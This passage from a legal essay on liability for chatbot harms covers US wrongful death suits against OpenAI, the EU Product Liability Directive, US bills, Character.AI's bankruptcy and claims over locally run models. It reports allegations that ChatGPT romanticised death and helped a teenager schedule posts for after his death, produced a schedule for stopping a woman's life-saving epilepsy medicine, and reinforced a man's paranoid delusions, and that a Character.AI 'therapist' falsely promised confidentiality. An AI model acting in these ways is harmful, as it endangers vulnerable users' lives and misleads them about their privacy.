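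One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and, at Mathias's request, helped him schedule posts to appear after he died. If that is true, the failure came about six months after OpenAI announced improved crisis responses. The case shows that families abroad can try to sue in American courts, although OpenAI may argue that a court closer to them should decide.

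Some cases do not depend on a person's state of mind. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. If the records show that she followed the schedule, doctors can explain how stopping the drug led to her death. That link should be easier to prove than the cause of a suicide.

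The eight states that sued OpenAI in October do not need to prove what caused any particular death, because deceiving consumers is itself unlawful. The states filed separately, but they share lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). These suits could force changes to ChatGPT sooner than a wrongful death trial, though any penalties might not go to the families.

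### Victims who never used the chatbot

Some claimants sue over harm that a user did to someone else. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, allege that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself. Adams had not agreed to any terms of use or misused the chatbot, but her heirs still have to link its answers to a killing that her son carried out.

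A separate suit over the same two deaths is in federal court. In April 2026 a judge there refused to pause it while the state case continued, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling concerned which courts may hear the dispute and did not address whether OpenAI was to blame.

Mass shootings raise the question of when a company must warn the police. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Families from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have filed seven suits over a school shooting in February 2026. They allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning"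 and did not tell the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

A duty to report every flagged account would refer many innocent people to the police, because false alarms are as hard to avoid here as in crisis detection. The case for a duty is stronger once an employee has read the conversations and judged the threat to be real.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled by legislation the dispute over whether software is a product or a service. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It counts software as a product, including software that runs on the manufacturer's servers, and it counts AI providers as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

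ChatGPT and Replika were on the market long before that date, so the 1985 directive, which does not mention software, still covers them. However, an update that substantially modifies a product makes it a new product. Replacing the underlying model might count as a substantial modification if it increases the risk in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee. Courts in the first European cases may therefore have to establish which version of a chatbot the person was using.

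A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, taking into account its "reasonably foreseeable use". How the provider labels the product therefore matters much less than under the AI Act's high-risk rules. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, and no contract term can exclude liability, so a statement in the terms of use that the chatbot does not replace a doctor would give its maker little protection. A court may still reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

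The directive compensates for death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". The depressed man in the earlier example would need a diagnosed worsening of his condition; unhappiness or lost friendships would not be enough. Financial loss and invasion of privacy do not count on their own. The man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend would have to use consumer law, and a woman whose photo someone had turned into a nude image with AI would have to prove both a recognised psychological injury and a defect in the image generator.

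Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut the presumption in either case. In a suicide case, the greatest uncertainty is often about the person rather than the software, so courts will have to decide whether that counts as technical or scientific complexity.

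Courts must also presume a defect when a product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question. This will help users of high-risk systems more than users of general chatbots, for which the AI Act sets few such rules.

The directive raises a similar dispute about speech, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered a case against an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a bad medical answer likewise does not make its software defective. Claimants would reply that the newspaper only carried the advice, while a chatbot's software produces it. Claimants seem to have the better argument,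 especially when they complain that the software failed to react to a crisis.

### The abandoned AI Liability Directive and the US bills

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault, including for harms the product rules leave out, such as discrimination. It also covered claims against users, but its presumption of causation would have applied to a private user only if that person had interfered with how the system ran or failed to control something they were required and able to control. Fault claims now depend on the law of each member state.

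In the US Congress, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court. OpenAI could then no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from some claims if they publish information about their models. It concerns AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use, so it would have little effect on someone who consults a chatbot alone.

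### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. In early December a buyer won the auction for its platform, subject to court approval, with a bid that the company valued at just over $32 million. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

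Secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are normally paid first, while people with injury claims usually wait with the ordinary creditors. Even if all creditors ranked equally, $32 million would cover at most 64 cents of each dollar of a $50 million debt, and the cash alone about 49 cents. The filing also pauses most lawsuits against the company, and a buyer in such a sale generally takes the business free of old claims. The service can therefore continue under a new owner while families who sued over its past conduct compete for what is left.

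Families who settled in January are in a better position than those who sue now, if they have been paid. Later claimants may have to seek compensation from insurers or other defendants. Google's role in the Garcia case is therefore more important than it first appeared, because a bankruptcy does not normally protect a solvent co-defendant.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale also includes users' conversations. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) cites a court filing by the attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C. The filing quotes a Character.AI "therapist" that promised a tester that anything shared would stay between them. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data behind its models. The company says it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. Adults'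 chats are to go to the buyer, so people to whom the company may owe compensation could also lose control of their private messages.

The EU directive addresses the problem of insolvent defendants only by allowing member states to set up compensation schemes for victims, "preferably not funded by public revenue". Compulsory insurance, which European countries already require of drivers, would be more reliable. Insurers would have a reason to check a companion app's safeguards before covering it. However, the cost could push small developers out of the market, and an app run anonymously from abroad would go uninsured.

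### Who could be sued over a model run at home

If the depressed man confides in a model running on his own computer, no company is providing him a service. But several people helped put the model there, and the table shows how a claim against each would fare under the EU directive or ordinary national law.

| Possible defendant | Basis for a claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Company that published the model | It supplied the model commercially, even if free of charge | It may show that the fault arose after the download |
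| Volunteer who published it as open source | Ordinary negligence | The directive excludes free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity |
| Person who altered it | Counts as a manufacturer after a substantial change, if they then supply it commercially | Often anonymous and unpaid |
| Model host | It knew of an illegal file and left it online | Protection from liability until it knows |
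| Private user who harmed someone else | National law on injury, privacy or insult | Finding the user, who may have no money |

The man's most realistic target is a company that published the model. As under the AI Act, supplying the model for free does not exempt the company if it did so as part of a commercial activity. But the directive excludes information and "mere source code", and the company could argue that a file of weights is closer to code than to a working program. That argument is weaker if the file comes with software that runs it.

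The publisher would next argue that the model was safe when released. This defence works if the man had installed a version without safeguards or had written a character that agrees with everything, but not if the original model already answered suicidal users badly. In that case, his family could ask the court for the publisher's test records, and it would help their case if the publisher had never tested such conversations. They would also need to get into his computer to find his own conversations, which the program may not have saved.

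In the United States, a downloaded model may be easier to classify as a product than ChatGPT is, because the company hands over a copy and has no further involvement. But the publisher would have a stronger free speech defence, since courts have sometimes treated published computer code as speech.

The sister who received the cloned voice message has little reason to sue the model's publisher, because the model did what its user asked. Her claim is against the sender. US courts let a claimant sue an unnamed "John Doe" and then demand records from the phone company or messaging service. Those records may identify the sender without a police investigation. She would still have to pay a lawyer before learning whether the sender can pay damages.
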